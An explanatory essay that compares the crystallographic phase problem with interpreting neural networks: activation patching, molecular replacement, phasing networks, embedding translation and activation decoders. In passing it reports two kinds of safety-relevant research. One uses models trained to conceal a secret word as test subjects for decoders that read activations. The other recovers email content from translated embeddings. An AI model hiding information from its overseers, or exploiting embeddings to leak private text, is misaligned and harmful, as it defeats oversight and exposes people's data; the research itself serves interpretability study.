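The second expression lets us calculate the response without changing the data. For example, suppose three sets of weights are equally probable, with g equal to 1, 2 and 3 and ΔL equal to 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The third set does best on the new text, so adding that text would make this set more probable and raise the average of g. The covariance of g and ΔL is −0.13, so the susceptibility is 0.13.

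Baker and colleagues applied this to the 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million parameters. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text. For each head, g was the rise in loss when only that head's weights varied. They calculated each head's response to many individual tokens in context and looked for patterns in the resulting table. Over 95% of the variation was common to all the heads in a layer. The next pattern accounted for less than 2%, but it separated the heads that earlier experiments had found to continue repeated sequences from the rest. The same separation appeared in all four training runs they examined. They consider the main limitation to be the accuracy of the method for sampling weights.

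Gordon, Baker and colleagues extended the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, in *Towards Spectroscopy* (January 2026). They calculated the responses to 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar responses. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks used for formatting, while different variable names following a multiplication sign were in the same cluster.

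Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoders came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, so differences between the models may explain some mismatches. Gordon and colleagues also caution that several features can be active for one token, but each token belongs to at most one cluster. The matches are evidence that both methods detect some of the same patterns in text, but they do not show that either method has found the parts of the network that process those patterns.

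Both papers take their analogies from areas of physics other than phasing. Baker and colleagues refer to condensed matter physics, where researchers infer a material's structure from its response to external fields. Gordon and colleagues refer to spectroscopy, which identifies a molecule's natural vibrations from the frequencies of light it absorbs or emits. They show that the response to each token is a weighted sum of responses to several underlying patterns in the data, as if the light contained a mixture of frequencies.

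This sum only partly resembles the sum of the native and heavy-atom waves. A heavy atom reveals a phase because the detector records the squared amplitude of the total wave, which creates the cosine term. Calculating a susceptibility involves no squaring, and there is no lost phase to recover.

A crystallographer can also repeat a measurement to check that a difference is real. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) notes that the susceptibility framework does not test whether a response is reproducible when training continues. Truong tested this with a different change to a small network's training, tripling a weight-shrinking setting for 200 steps. Repeated runs from the same point in training gave very similar responses, with a reliability of 0.93 out of 1.

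Truong then used 15 measurements of the network's internal state to look for points in other training runs that would respond the same way. The measurements appeared to improve the matches by 16%, but a placebo version of them did at least as well 30% of the time. So a reproducible response was not enough to identify equivalent states in different networks.

### Changes in the rest of the network

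The equation for isomorphous replacement assumes that the heavy atoms' wave adds to the native wave and that the native wave stays the same. Changing one activation leaves all earlier activations unchanged, so that part of the network meets the second condition better than any real heavy-atom derivative does. But later layers respond to the change, and their responses are generally not additive.

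In the earlier example, removing A, B or both reduces the neuron's output from 1 to 0, so the separate effects of removing A and B don't add up to the effect of removing both. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that patching measures a component's own effect plus interaction terms that depend on the state of other components. These terms are negligible when the network behaves almost linearly between the original and patched activations, and they grow as the activations move further apart. Small changes are therefore safer, just as small differences between crystals are.

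Networks can also compensate for a change. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" by copying the name "Mary". If an investigator disables these heads, backup heads do part of their job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another model in which such compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. The drop in the output would then reflect only about 30% of the disabled component's contribution.

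The backup heads are hard to find by changing one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of disabling each one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.60 at identifying eight known backup heads. The score was 0.94 when the heads were ranked by how much their effects grew after the main heads had been disabled.

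Some apparent compensation may already be present before the change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that some heads in the intact model oppose the main heads' prediction. Disabling the main heads also weakens this opposition, so the output falls by less than expected. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, other heads' opposition fell almost to zero and backup heads contributed more.

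When other parts of a network compensate for an intervention, the measured difference includes more than the intended change, which spoils the simple calculation much as a protein does when it moves on binding mercury. An investigator with full access to the network can record every later activation and see which ones changed. The investigator can also use path patching to let a change reach only one chosen component while the others receive their original inputs, but crystallographers have no comparable way to hold a protein's atoms in place.

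Holding the other activations fixed can create combinations that the network would never produce. In the toy network, the steering vector (0, −1) gave a neuron an activation of −1, which a ReLU cannot output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions push activations outside their natural range, and notes that some experiments multiply features by as much as 15. An intervention can then produce the expected output through an unusual mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites one study in which patching worked through a normally dormant pathway, and another that disputed how often this happens in practice.

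### Changing only the input

An investigator who sees only a network's outputs can change its inputs but cannot patch its activations. Changing the inputs is enough for the squaring neuron in the first section, and the calculation is the same as for a heavy atom. The first two sites gave 9 and 1 separately but 16 together, and the extra 6 is the cosine term, 2 × 3 × 1 × cos 0°. If the weights were complex numbers, the input (1, i, 0, 0) would give the sine of the angle between them, which is what the second derivative supplied.

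This works because the neuron adds its weighted inputs before squaring the total. Language models do not combine text this way. Adding a sentence to the end of a prompt leaves the hidden states for the earlier text unchanged, but the later hidden states depend on the old and new text together, through many nonlinear steps. The logits contain no separate term for the added sentence. The investigator can measure how much the output changed, but usually cannot infer from that measurement how the sentence changed the hidden state.

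## Known structures and learned expectations

Most protein crystallographers today find their phases without heavy atoms, using a method called molecular replacement. They place the known structure of a similar molecule in the new crystal and use it to calculate approximate phases. Simpkin, Thomas and colleagues (2022) report in *MrParse* that this method accounted for 86% of the crystal structures added in 2021 to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures. *Slice’N’Dice* puts the share at 92.8% for the year to October 2024.

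### Borrowing phases from a similar molecule

Placing the molecule takes three angles for its orientation and three coordinates for its position. Trying 100 values of each would take a trillion trials, but the experimenter can use the autocorrelation to search for the orientation first and then the position, which takes only two million trials in total. Vectors between atoms in the same molecule rotate with the molecule but don't change when it shifts, so they indicate its orientation. Vectors between neighbouring copies of the molecule then indicate its position. Modern programs mostly score each placement by how probable it makes the measured data.

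The experimenter then calculates the placed molecule's phases and combines them with the measured amplitudes. Suppose the four-site cell with density (3, 1, 0, 0) is unknown, but a related crystal has density (3, 2, 0, 0). The related crystal's phase for h = 1 is 33.7°, while the true phase is 18.4°. Combining the related crystal's phases with the measured amplitudes gives the map (2.82, 1.38, 0.18, −0.38). The light atom's density in this map is closer to the true value of 1 than to the related crystal's value of 2. If the experimenter sets the last two sites to zero and recalculates the phase, it becomes 26.1°, and further rounds bring it to 18.4°. In a real crystal, errors in the starting model can remain after this refinement.

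How similar the model must be depends on the resolution of the data, as McCoy, Sammito and Read (2022) explain in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*. With data better than about 1 Å, a single atom can be enough to start from. At 2.2 Å, the median resolution in the archive, a short piece of helix may work. By about 3 Å, the model usually has to cover the whole structure with a typical error below 1 Å. When the archive contained no suitable model, crystallographers went back to heavy atoms or anomalous scattering, as *Putting AlphaFold models to work with phenix.process_predicted_model and ISOLDE* describes.

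### Predicted proteins as starting models

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, greatly reduced the number of proteins without a suitable model. It predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, using the sequences of related proteins and what it learned from the archive. McCoy and colleagues took AlphaFold2's entries in a blind prediction contest and tested them on the contest's 34 crystals. The predictions solved 31 of them and part of two more. The remaining crystal was a coiled coil, in which helices wind around each other, and a generic piece of helix solved it instead.

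In *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023) chose harder cases. They took all 215 protein structures from a six-month period that other researchers had solved with anomalous scattering, usually a sign that those researchers expected molecular replacement to fail. They discarded the anomalous differences and started again from AlphaFold predictions. Their program placed 208 of the predictions and produced good maps for 187 structures (87%). After each round, the program gave the rebuilt model back to AlphaFold as a template, so the diffraction data could improve the next prediction. AlphaFold's confidence scores helped predict success. On average, 90% of the amino acids had at least moderate confidence scores in the successful cases, compared with 50% in the failures.

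*The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement* (Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden, 2024) reports that lightly edited predictions solved 356 (87.7%) of a later set of 406 such structures. Cutting the predictions into smaller parts, using other prediction programs and trying ideal helices raised the total to 394 (97%). Seven of the 12 failures contained coiled coils, compared with 12% of the easy cases, and several had few known relatives. AlphaFold3 predictions solved only one of the 12. The set was easier than it sounds, because 145 of the 406 could have been solved using structures already in the archive.

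A predicted structure can solve the phase problem when heavy-atom methods fail. *AlphaFold-assisted structure determination of a bacterial protein of unknown function* describes a protein whose selenium-labelled crystals did not diffract and whose soaked crystals gave no heavy-atom signal. A prediction of one part of the protein was enough to solve all three of its crystal forms.

RNA is harder. *Crystal structure of a tRNA acceptor-stem mimic at 1.94 Å resolution* reports that AlphaFold3 predicted which bases would pair in a small RNA complex, but its models were too poor to phase the crystal. The likely reason is a shortage of training examples. In August 2025, the archive held 236,889 protein structures but only about 9,000 of RNA.

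### Networks that estimate phases

A neural network can also learn to find phases without a model of the molecule. Calculating a diffraction pattern from a structure is easy, so researchers can generate as many training examples as they like. *A deep learning solution for crystallographic structure determination* (2023) cut pairs of amino acids out of about 24,000 archived proteins and trained a network to turn their autocorrelation maps into electron density. *Completion of partial structures using Patterson maps with the CrysFormer machine-learning model* describes a later network from the same line of research that uses autocorrelation maps to improve AlphaFold predictions.

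In 2024, Anders Larsen, Toms Rekis and Anders Madsen published PhAI, the result that attracted the most attention. According to Physics Today's *AI can solve the crystallographic phase problem* (2024), they trained it on 49 million artificial crystal structures and tested it on 2,300 real ones. It solved all the real structures with 10–20% of the data that direct methods usually need. However, the molecules had at most about 50 atoms, the cells were only about 10 Å across, and the crystals had simple symmetries that restrict every phase to 0° or 180°.

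In *Phase seeding may provide a gateway to structure solution by deep learning*, Madsen (2025) explains why crystals with larger unit cells are harder to solve. Doubling all three edges of the cell gives eight times as many reflections, and in most crystals without a centre of symmetry the phases can take any value. Phase seeding gives the network an easier task. Carrozzini and colleagues showed in 2025 that existing programs can often complete a structure if they start with the correct quadrant for the phases of as few as 10% of the strong reflections. A phase in the correct quadrant is at most 45° from the quadrant's centre. The seeds helped moderately with small molecules and much more with large ones. These tests used complete data at atomic resolution, and the team left open how a network would produce the seeds.

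Li and colleagues presented such a network, PhiGen, in September 2026. It is the triplet-based network described earlier, and it starts with random phases and adjusts them repeatedly while holding the measured amplitudes fixed. For their broadest test, they trained it on about 102,000 computed structures and tested it on 4,047 others with noise-free data at 1 Å. They compared it with Superflip, which uses charge flipping, and SHELXS, which uses direct methods. They also trained separate versions for incomplete or low-resolution data.

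| Simulated test | PhiGen | Superflip | SHELXS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystals without a centre of symmetry, 1 Å | 92.8% | 72.9% | 24.1% |
| Organic crystals, 2 Å | 85.7% | 10.5% | 25.8% |
| Organic crystals, strongest 10% of reflections | 88.5% | 14.4% | 30.1% |
| Organic crystals, limited range of angles | 76.7% | 18.4% | 20.6% |
| Zeolite powders, 3 Å | 84.2% | 1.0% | not tested |

The comparison in the first row favours PhiGen because Li and colleagues generated ten sets of phases for each crystal and used the reference structure to choose the best one. They call this a best-case evaluation. If each PhiGen output had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one of ten would be right 89% of the time. SHELXS made 10,000 attempts and Superflip made 20, but neither could use the reference structure to choose among them.

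An experimenter without the reference structure would also find it hard to choose among the ten outputs, because PhiGen imposes the measured amplitudes on each one and all ten therefore fit them perfectly. The experimenter would have to look at the maps, or try to extend each set of phases and see which one led to a sensible structure.

Li and colleagues did something close to this with real powder data from two zeolites, ZSM-25 and TNU-9. Zeolites are porous crystals, and powder measurements merge many of their reflections. For ZSM-25, one of four PhiGen outputs gave 181 roughly correct phases at 3 Å. Superflip used these as a seed and extended them to 1.3 Å, and the final map showed all 16 independent positions of the framework's tetrahedral atoms. For TNU-9, only one of 40 outputs worked. Superflip's own seeds failed in all four attempts for ZSM-25 and all 40 for TNU-9. This is good evidence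 that PhiGen can start solutions that older programs cannot, though its individual outputs are often wrong.

### What the diffraction data add

A network trained on many structures may predict new ones well without using the measurements. *XDXD* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. Its network takes a crystal's chemical composition and diffraction amplitudes and produces atomic positions instead of phases. It was trained on 395,117 patterns simulated from known small-molecule structures and tested on about 24,000 measured crystals. For each crystal, the network generated 16 candidates and kept the one whose calculated pattern best matched the measured one, so the choice did not require the true structure. With data limited to 2.0 Å resolution, 70.4% of the chosen structures were correct. The rate was above 80% for crystals with fewer than 52 non-hydrogen atoms and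 about 40% for those with 160 to 200.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the diffraction data and allowed only one attempt per crystal, using a separate validation set:

| Diffraction data | Correct structures |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| To 3.0 Å | 53% |
| To 1.5 Å | 65% |

Chemical knowledge alone therefore gave about half of the best score. Data to 3.0 Å added 19 percentage points, and extending the data to 1.5 Å added only another 12, despite providing roughly eight times as many reflections.

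These figures do not cleanly separate the contribution of learned expectations from that of the diffraction data, because those expectations also help the network interpret the data. Direct methods would usually fail at 3.0 Å. A fuller comparison would include a solver that was given the same data but had not been trained on real crystals.

The two eight-site crystals with identical intensities show why the test without data is useful. Suppose 90% of the training examples have the two-pair arrangement and 10% have the three-and-one arrangement. A network that always predicts "two-pair" from these intensities will be right 90% of the time on similar crystals, even though both arrangements produce the same intensities. On a collection with the opposite proportions, it would be right only 10% of the time. Pauling and Shappell also used outside knowledge to choose between two arrangements of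 bixbyite, but they could state their reason and check it against the distances between atoms.

The reasons behind a phasing network's answer are much harder to examine. Madsen points out that PhAI's phasing algorithm is hidden within its layers. PhAI's success at 2 Å might mean that it has learned relationships among phases beyond those that follow from positive density and separate atoms. Crystallographers have all of its weights, but they would have to interpret the network to find out whether it has.

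### Translating one model's vectors into another's

Molecular replacement works because related molecules have similar shapes. Some researchers think different neural networks also arrange what they represent in similar ways. If so, an investigator could use a well-understood model to interpret an unfamiliar one.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested this on embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Two such models usually give unrelated vectors for the same text. Jha and colleagues wanted to translate vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one without any text embedded by both. They took their approach from research on translating words and images, not from crystallography, but it addresses a similar alignment problem.

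A two-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose half of one model's vectors point near 0°, 30% near 90° and 20% near 200°, while the other model has the same proportions near 40°, 130° and 240°. An investigator who does not know which text produced any vector can still align the two distributions by rotating the first set by 40°. If both sets instead had three equal groups 120° apart, three rotations would work equally well.

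The method, vec2vec, learns more flexible translations than rotations. Jha and colleagues trained it on a million vectors from each model, made from different texts, with several conditions:

- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from the target model's own.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors.

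They then checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates to each translated vector was the target model's vector for the same text. For pairs of models built on different base networks, the nearest candidate was correct 82% to 100% of the time, whereas guessing would almost never succeed. Scores were also near 100% for pairs that shared a base network, but the untranslated vectors did just as well, so these pairs are not evidence for the method.

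The method worked less well further from its training conditions. On medical records, translations between models with different base networks succeeded between 1% and 60% of the time. Translations into the space of CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, succeeded at most 35% of the time, and two of the five source models scored 1% or less. For one pair of text models, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% when Jha and colleagues had only 50,000 vectors from the source model, and to 1% when they had 10,000. Removing either the inner-product condition or the there-and-back condition reduced the success rate to zero. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several runs. *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a follow-up, uses linear transformations for the same task.

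The translated vectors still carried information about the texts. Jha and colleagues used a method designed for known models to generate approximate versions of 50 company emails from them. For some pairs of models, a language model classified 80% of these versions as revealing information about the original email.

Jha and colleagues' method recovers less than molecular replacement does. A crystallographer who uses phases from a known structure gets a map of the new crystal, including the parts that differ from the known one. Jha and colleagues learn what vector the known model would have given a text, but not how the unknown model computed its own vector.

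Borrowing individual features has a similar limit. Even when a feature of one model matches a pattern in another, as in the comparison of two Pythia models, the investigator still has to find the corresponding direction in the new model and work out how later layers use it.

### Decoders that put activations into words

Another approach is to train a language model to take activations as input and describe them. Barez and colleagues describe an early version, LatentQA, in which researchers give a model an instruction, such as a persona to adopt, and record its activations. They then train a second model to answer questions about the instruction from the activations alone. Because the researchers know the instruction, they have the correct answers to train on. It was unclear how well such decoders would handle other kinds of questions.

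In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on more varied tasks, with about a million examples in total. The added tasks included classifying texts and predicting the words before or after a recorded passage. They trained each decoder on one model's activations and then applied it to altered versions of that model, much as a crystallographer uses the known structure of a related molecule to solve a new one.

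In one test, other researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, the altered models had learned facts about fictional people, such as their favourite foods. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, the decoders for openly available models answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from 5% without decoder training. The prompt did not contain the answers, so the decoders could not have found them by recovering the input text.

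Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their decoders often guess wrongly without indicating any doubt. They also cite evidence that models explain their own activations better than another model's, so the relationship between the decoder and the model it decodes matters here too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that further training can give a decoder blind spots for particular concepts. A decoder's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

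Natural language autoencoders can be trained without a correct answer for each activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. To get readable text, they first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. At that stage the rebuilt activations accounted for 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

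Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by changing the model's hidden state. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two to the model's hidden state changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The description therefore contained something that influenced the next line, but it was not a complete account of the plan.

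Many details in these descriptions are wrong. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. From the descriptions alone, a language model could pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. But the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. A claim that the text does not support can still be true of the model, since a plan to write "rabbit" can exist before the word appears, but this is harder to argue for invented names.

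When Lek and colleagues repeated the training, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The training rewards any wording that helps rebuild the activation, and a wrong name that resembles the right one may help. The training can also fail to reward correct information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of the other two is still zero, so the best single guess has the same expected error as before. The same averaging problem blurred the output of Crasmaru's phase solver. Lek and colleagues also tested an alternative that models the whole range of activations that fit a description, which kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

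*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a more basic objection. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it explains what the activation does in the network. Reconstruction is also a weaker test than XDXD's comparison with measured amplitudes, because physics fixes the formula that turns atomic positions into amplitudes, whereas the network that turns descriptions into activations is trained alongside the one that writes them. The two networks could come to rely on wording that means something different to a human reader.

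### The missing archive

Molecular replacement and AlphaFold both depend on an archive of structures that researchers have checked against measured data. Researchers have no comparable collection of networks whose internal workings they know, so they train decoders on substitutes. LatentQA's answers come from the instructions researchers gave the model, and the natural language autoencoders start from summaries of the preceding text. These substitutes are reliable information about what went into the model, but not about how the model used it. Models with planted secrets are closer to networks with known internal workings, since researchers know what the training added, though not which weights store it or how.

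Artificial examples could fill the gap, as they did for PhAI. Researchers can build networks whose weights or circuits they know, such as Elser and Lal's random logic circuits. But PhAI's artificial crystals were useful because they resemble real ones. Their atoms are at realistic distances and scatter X-rays in the same way. It is much less clear that a random circuit resembles anything inside a language model, so a decoder trained on such circuits might do well on other artificial circuits and still fail on the models people use.

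## When every phase or every weight is known

All the phasing methods described so far make up for the lack of a lens that can focus hard X-rays. Magnetic lenses can focus electrons, so an electron microscope can record an image of a crystal as well as its diffraction pattern, and the image keeps the phases. The work that remains once the phases are known is more like the work facing someone who has all of a network's weights.

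### Phases from an image

An image records where each ripple's crests lie, so the image's Fourier transform contains the phases. Aaron Klug realised in 1968 that a computer could read them from a scanned micrograph, and his work on electron microscopy won the 1982 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The microscope's lens swaps crests and troughs at some spacings, which changes those phases by 180°, but microscopists can calculate from the focus setting which ripples it has reversed.

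Electron diffraction patterns lose the phases, as X-ray patterns do, but their intensities are also harder to interpret. Electrons interact so strongly with matter that many scatter more than once. A wave that scatters first by reflection k and then by reflection h − k leaves the crystal in the same direction as a wave that scatters once by reflection h. The intensity of that spot is therefore no longer the square of one structure factor, and a spot can appear even where the structure factor is zero. John Cowley complained in 1968 that many people still took it on faith that such intensities could not reveal a structure. Researchers now reduce the effect by using very thin crystals or averaging over many beam directions.

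But multiple scattering also carries some phase information, because how the two waves interfere depends on the triplet phase. In the two eight-site crystals with identical intensities, the triplet 1 + 1 = 2 has a phase of 180° for the two-pair crystal and 0° for the three-and-one crystal. Suppose an experimenter tilts each crystal so that only these reflections are strong. For h = 2, the direct wave has an amplitude of 2. If the twice-scattered wave has an amplitude of 0.2 and is in step with the direct wave when the triplet phase is 0°, the intensity is 2.2² = 4.84 for the three-and-one crystal and 1.8² = 3.24 for the two-pair crystal. Single scattering alone gives 4 for both. To use this difference, the experimenter would need to know the crystal's thickness and tilt accurately.

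### Fitting atoms into a map

Even with perfect phases, someone still has to decide where the atoms are in the map, and this can be ambiguous if the data stop at low resolution. Keeping only the lowest orders of the two-pair crystal (h = 0, h = 1 and its mirror image h = 7), with their correct phases, gives the map

(0.50, 0.75, 0.85, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.25).

The four atoms, at sites 0, 1, 3 and 4, have merged into one broad hump that peaks at site 2, which is empty. Exactly two arrangements of four identical atoms produce this map. One is the true crystal, and the other is the three-and-one crystal shifted by one site, to sites 1, 2, 3 and 6. The next order, h = 2, distinguishes them because its structure factor is 2 for the true crystal and −2 for the other. A chemist who knew that the atoms came in bonded pairs could choose correctly without the h = 2 structure factor.

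The same thing happened on a larger scale with bacteriorhodopsin, a protein from the membrane of a salt-loving microbe. In 1975 Richard Henderson and Nigel Unwin used phases from images to map it at a resolution of 7 Å. They could see seven rods, which they recognised as helices, but could not tell which stretch of the amino acid chain formed which rod. There are 5,040 ways to match seven stretches to seven rods. In 1990 Henderson and colleagues published an atomic model based on a much more detailed map.

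Better maps leave crystallographers with smaller choices to make. For example, the side chain of the amino acid asparagine forks at its end into an oxygen atom and a nitrogen atom. The two atoms differ by one electron, so at ordinary resolutions the density looks the same whichever way round they are. Crystallographers usually choose by looking at the neighbouring atoms, since the nitrogen has hydrogen atoms to share in a hydrogen bond and the oxygen does not.

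Chemistry rules out most of the other choices before anyone looks at the map. Crystallographers normally know the order of the amino acids, and bond lengths and the angles between bonds barely vary. A protein of 1,000 atoms has 3,000 coordinates, but its shape varies mostly through rotations about bonds. It has around 125 amino acids with roughly four such rotations each, so about 500 numbers describe its shape.

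### What an open network leaves unknown

One can argue that interpreting a network is not a phase problem when the investigator has full access to it, because nothing is left to measure. The investigator still lacks a shorter description of what the network does, but summarising a known object is a different task from measuring an unknown one. Similarly, nobody calls it a phase problem when a complete list of an enzyme's atoms fails to explain how the enzyme works.

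The reply is that the useful description of the network is hidden even when every weight is known. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose treating an explanation as the unknown in a statistical model, inferred from records of the network's computation. The activations are then the data, and it makes sense to ask whether they determine the explanation and how uncertain that explanation is.

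This seems right about identifiability, but the missing thing is now an explanation rather than a phase. Each phase had a definite value that the detector did not record, whereas a network might have no single correct explanation. In that case, no amount of data or computing could find one.

### Many explanations of one small network

The same group tested this directly in an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), by training networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

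They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can perform its task alone. They tried deleting every combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

One neuron can have two interpretations. For example, if a neuron adds two binary inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0 counts as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Now suppose a network uses two such neurons to compute XOR. XOR is 1 when OR is on and AND is off, so we could call the first neuron OR and the second AND, or the other way round. Both labelings predict every output.

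Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and searching the network for neurons that behaved like each formula's intermediate steps. As in activation patching, they replaced an intermediate value with one from another input, in both the formula and the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both formulas passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

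As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

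These counts probably exaggerate the problem, because a circuit and the same circuit with one unnecessary neuron count separately. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest circuits still left more than one explanation. The network can also contain two circuits that can each do the job if the other fails, and finding both would reveal this redundancy. The eight-site crystals are different because only one of them was in the beam. It is also harder to explain two incompatible interpretations of the same neuron as redundancy.

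Méloux and colleagues discuss whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that make identical predictions from different basic quantities. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network might be satisfied with any explanation that works.

### How many neurons are necessary

Language models are too large for this kind of enumeration, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. In an earlier demonstration published by the interpretability company Goodfire, the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba", whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and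 groups of 12 neurons, each with 4,096 subsets.

In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that had large effects when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help to recall capitals.

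But when Yavuz resampled the neurons' activations, replacing them with their values from other capital questions, the gap hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around values of about 2.5. Setting a neuron to zero therefore removed a constant that the model relied on rather than information about a particular city. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because most random neurons don't supply such a constant.

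A second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz ran each model on the question of who the main character is, and copied 12 activations from that run into the run on the full question. For most questions, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, as in Goodfire's demonstration. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

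| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer changed | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons needed for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Changed questions where two separate subsets each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Changing an answer rarely required all 12 neurons, and for 17 of the 28 changed answers, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. A close decision is easy to change in several ways, so finding two separate subsets that work partly reflects how close the decision was.

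Zeroing and resampling no longer gave conflicting results in this experiment, since substituting activations from an unrelated question also did substantial damage. These neurons therefore carried something specific to the question. But some of the patching effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba". Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and the counts cover only alternatives within the 12 selected neurons, so others may exist outside them.

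### Neurons or directions

Many of these ambiguities would shrink if researchers knew a network's natural units, as crystallographers know that their maps contain atoms. Individual neurons are an obvious candidate because functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately. Unlike in a layer of squared neurons, rotating the hidden state before a ReLU changes the network's output, so the neurons are not an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

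The neurons discussed here belong to a language model's MLP blocks, which read from the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), apply a nonlinear function and add the result back. The same argument does not apply to the residual stream itself, because no nonlinear function acts on its entries one at a time. The surrounding weights can therefore usually compensate for a rotation.

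However, the choice of axes does not guarantee that people can understand the neurons. In 2023 the Transformer Circuits Thread argued that neurons are the natural units of computation but not of human understanding, because many respond to unrelated things. Its best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The superposition hypothesis, which led many researchers to use sparse autoencoders, explains such mixtures as compression.

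Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped establish the older view but rejected much of it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the famous examples came from misread evidence, weak tools and flaws in early network designs. Originally, almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Changing the network's design, while keeping its size and training data the same, raised the share to 99–100%.

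Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many of the apparent mixtures seem to arise when a neuron's original function broadens during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

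Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold below which activations are ignored, and on what counts as one job. Critics object on this point too. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

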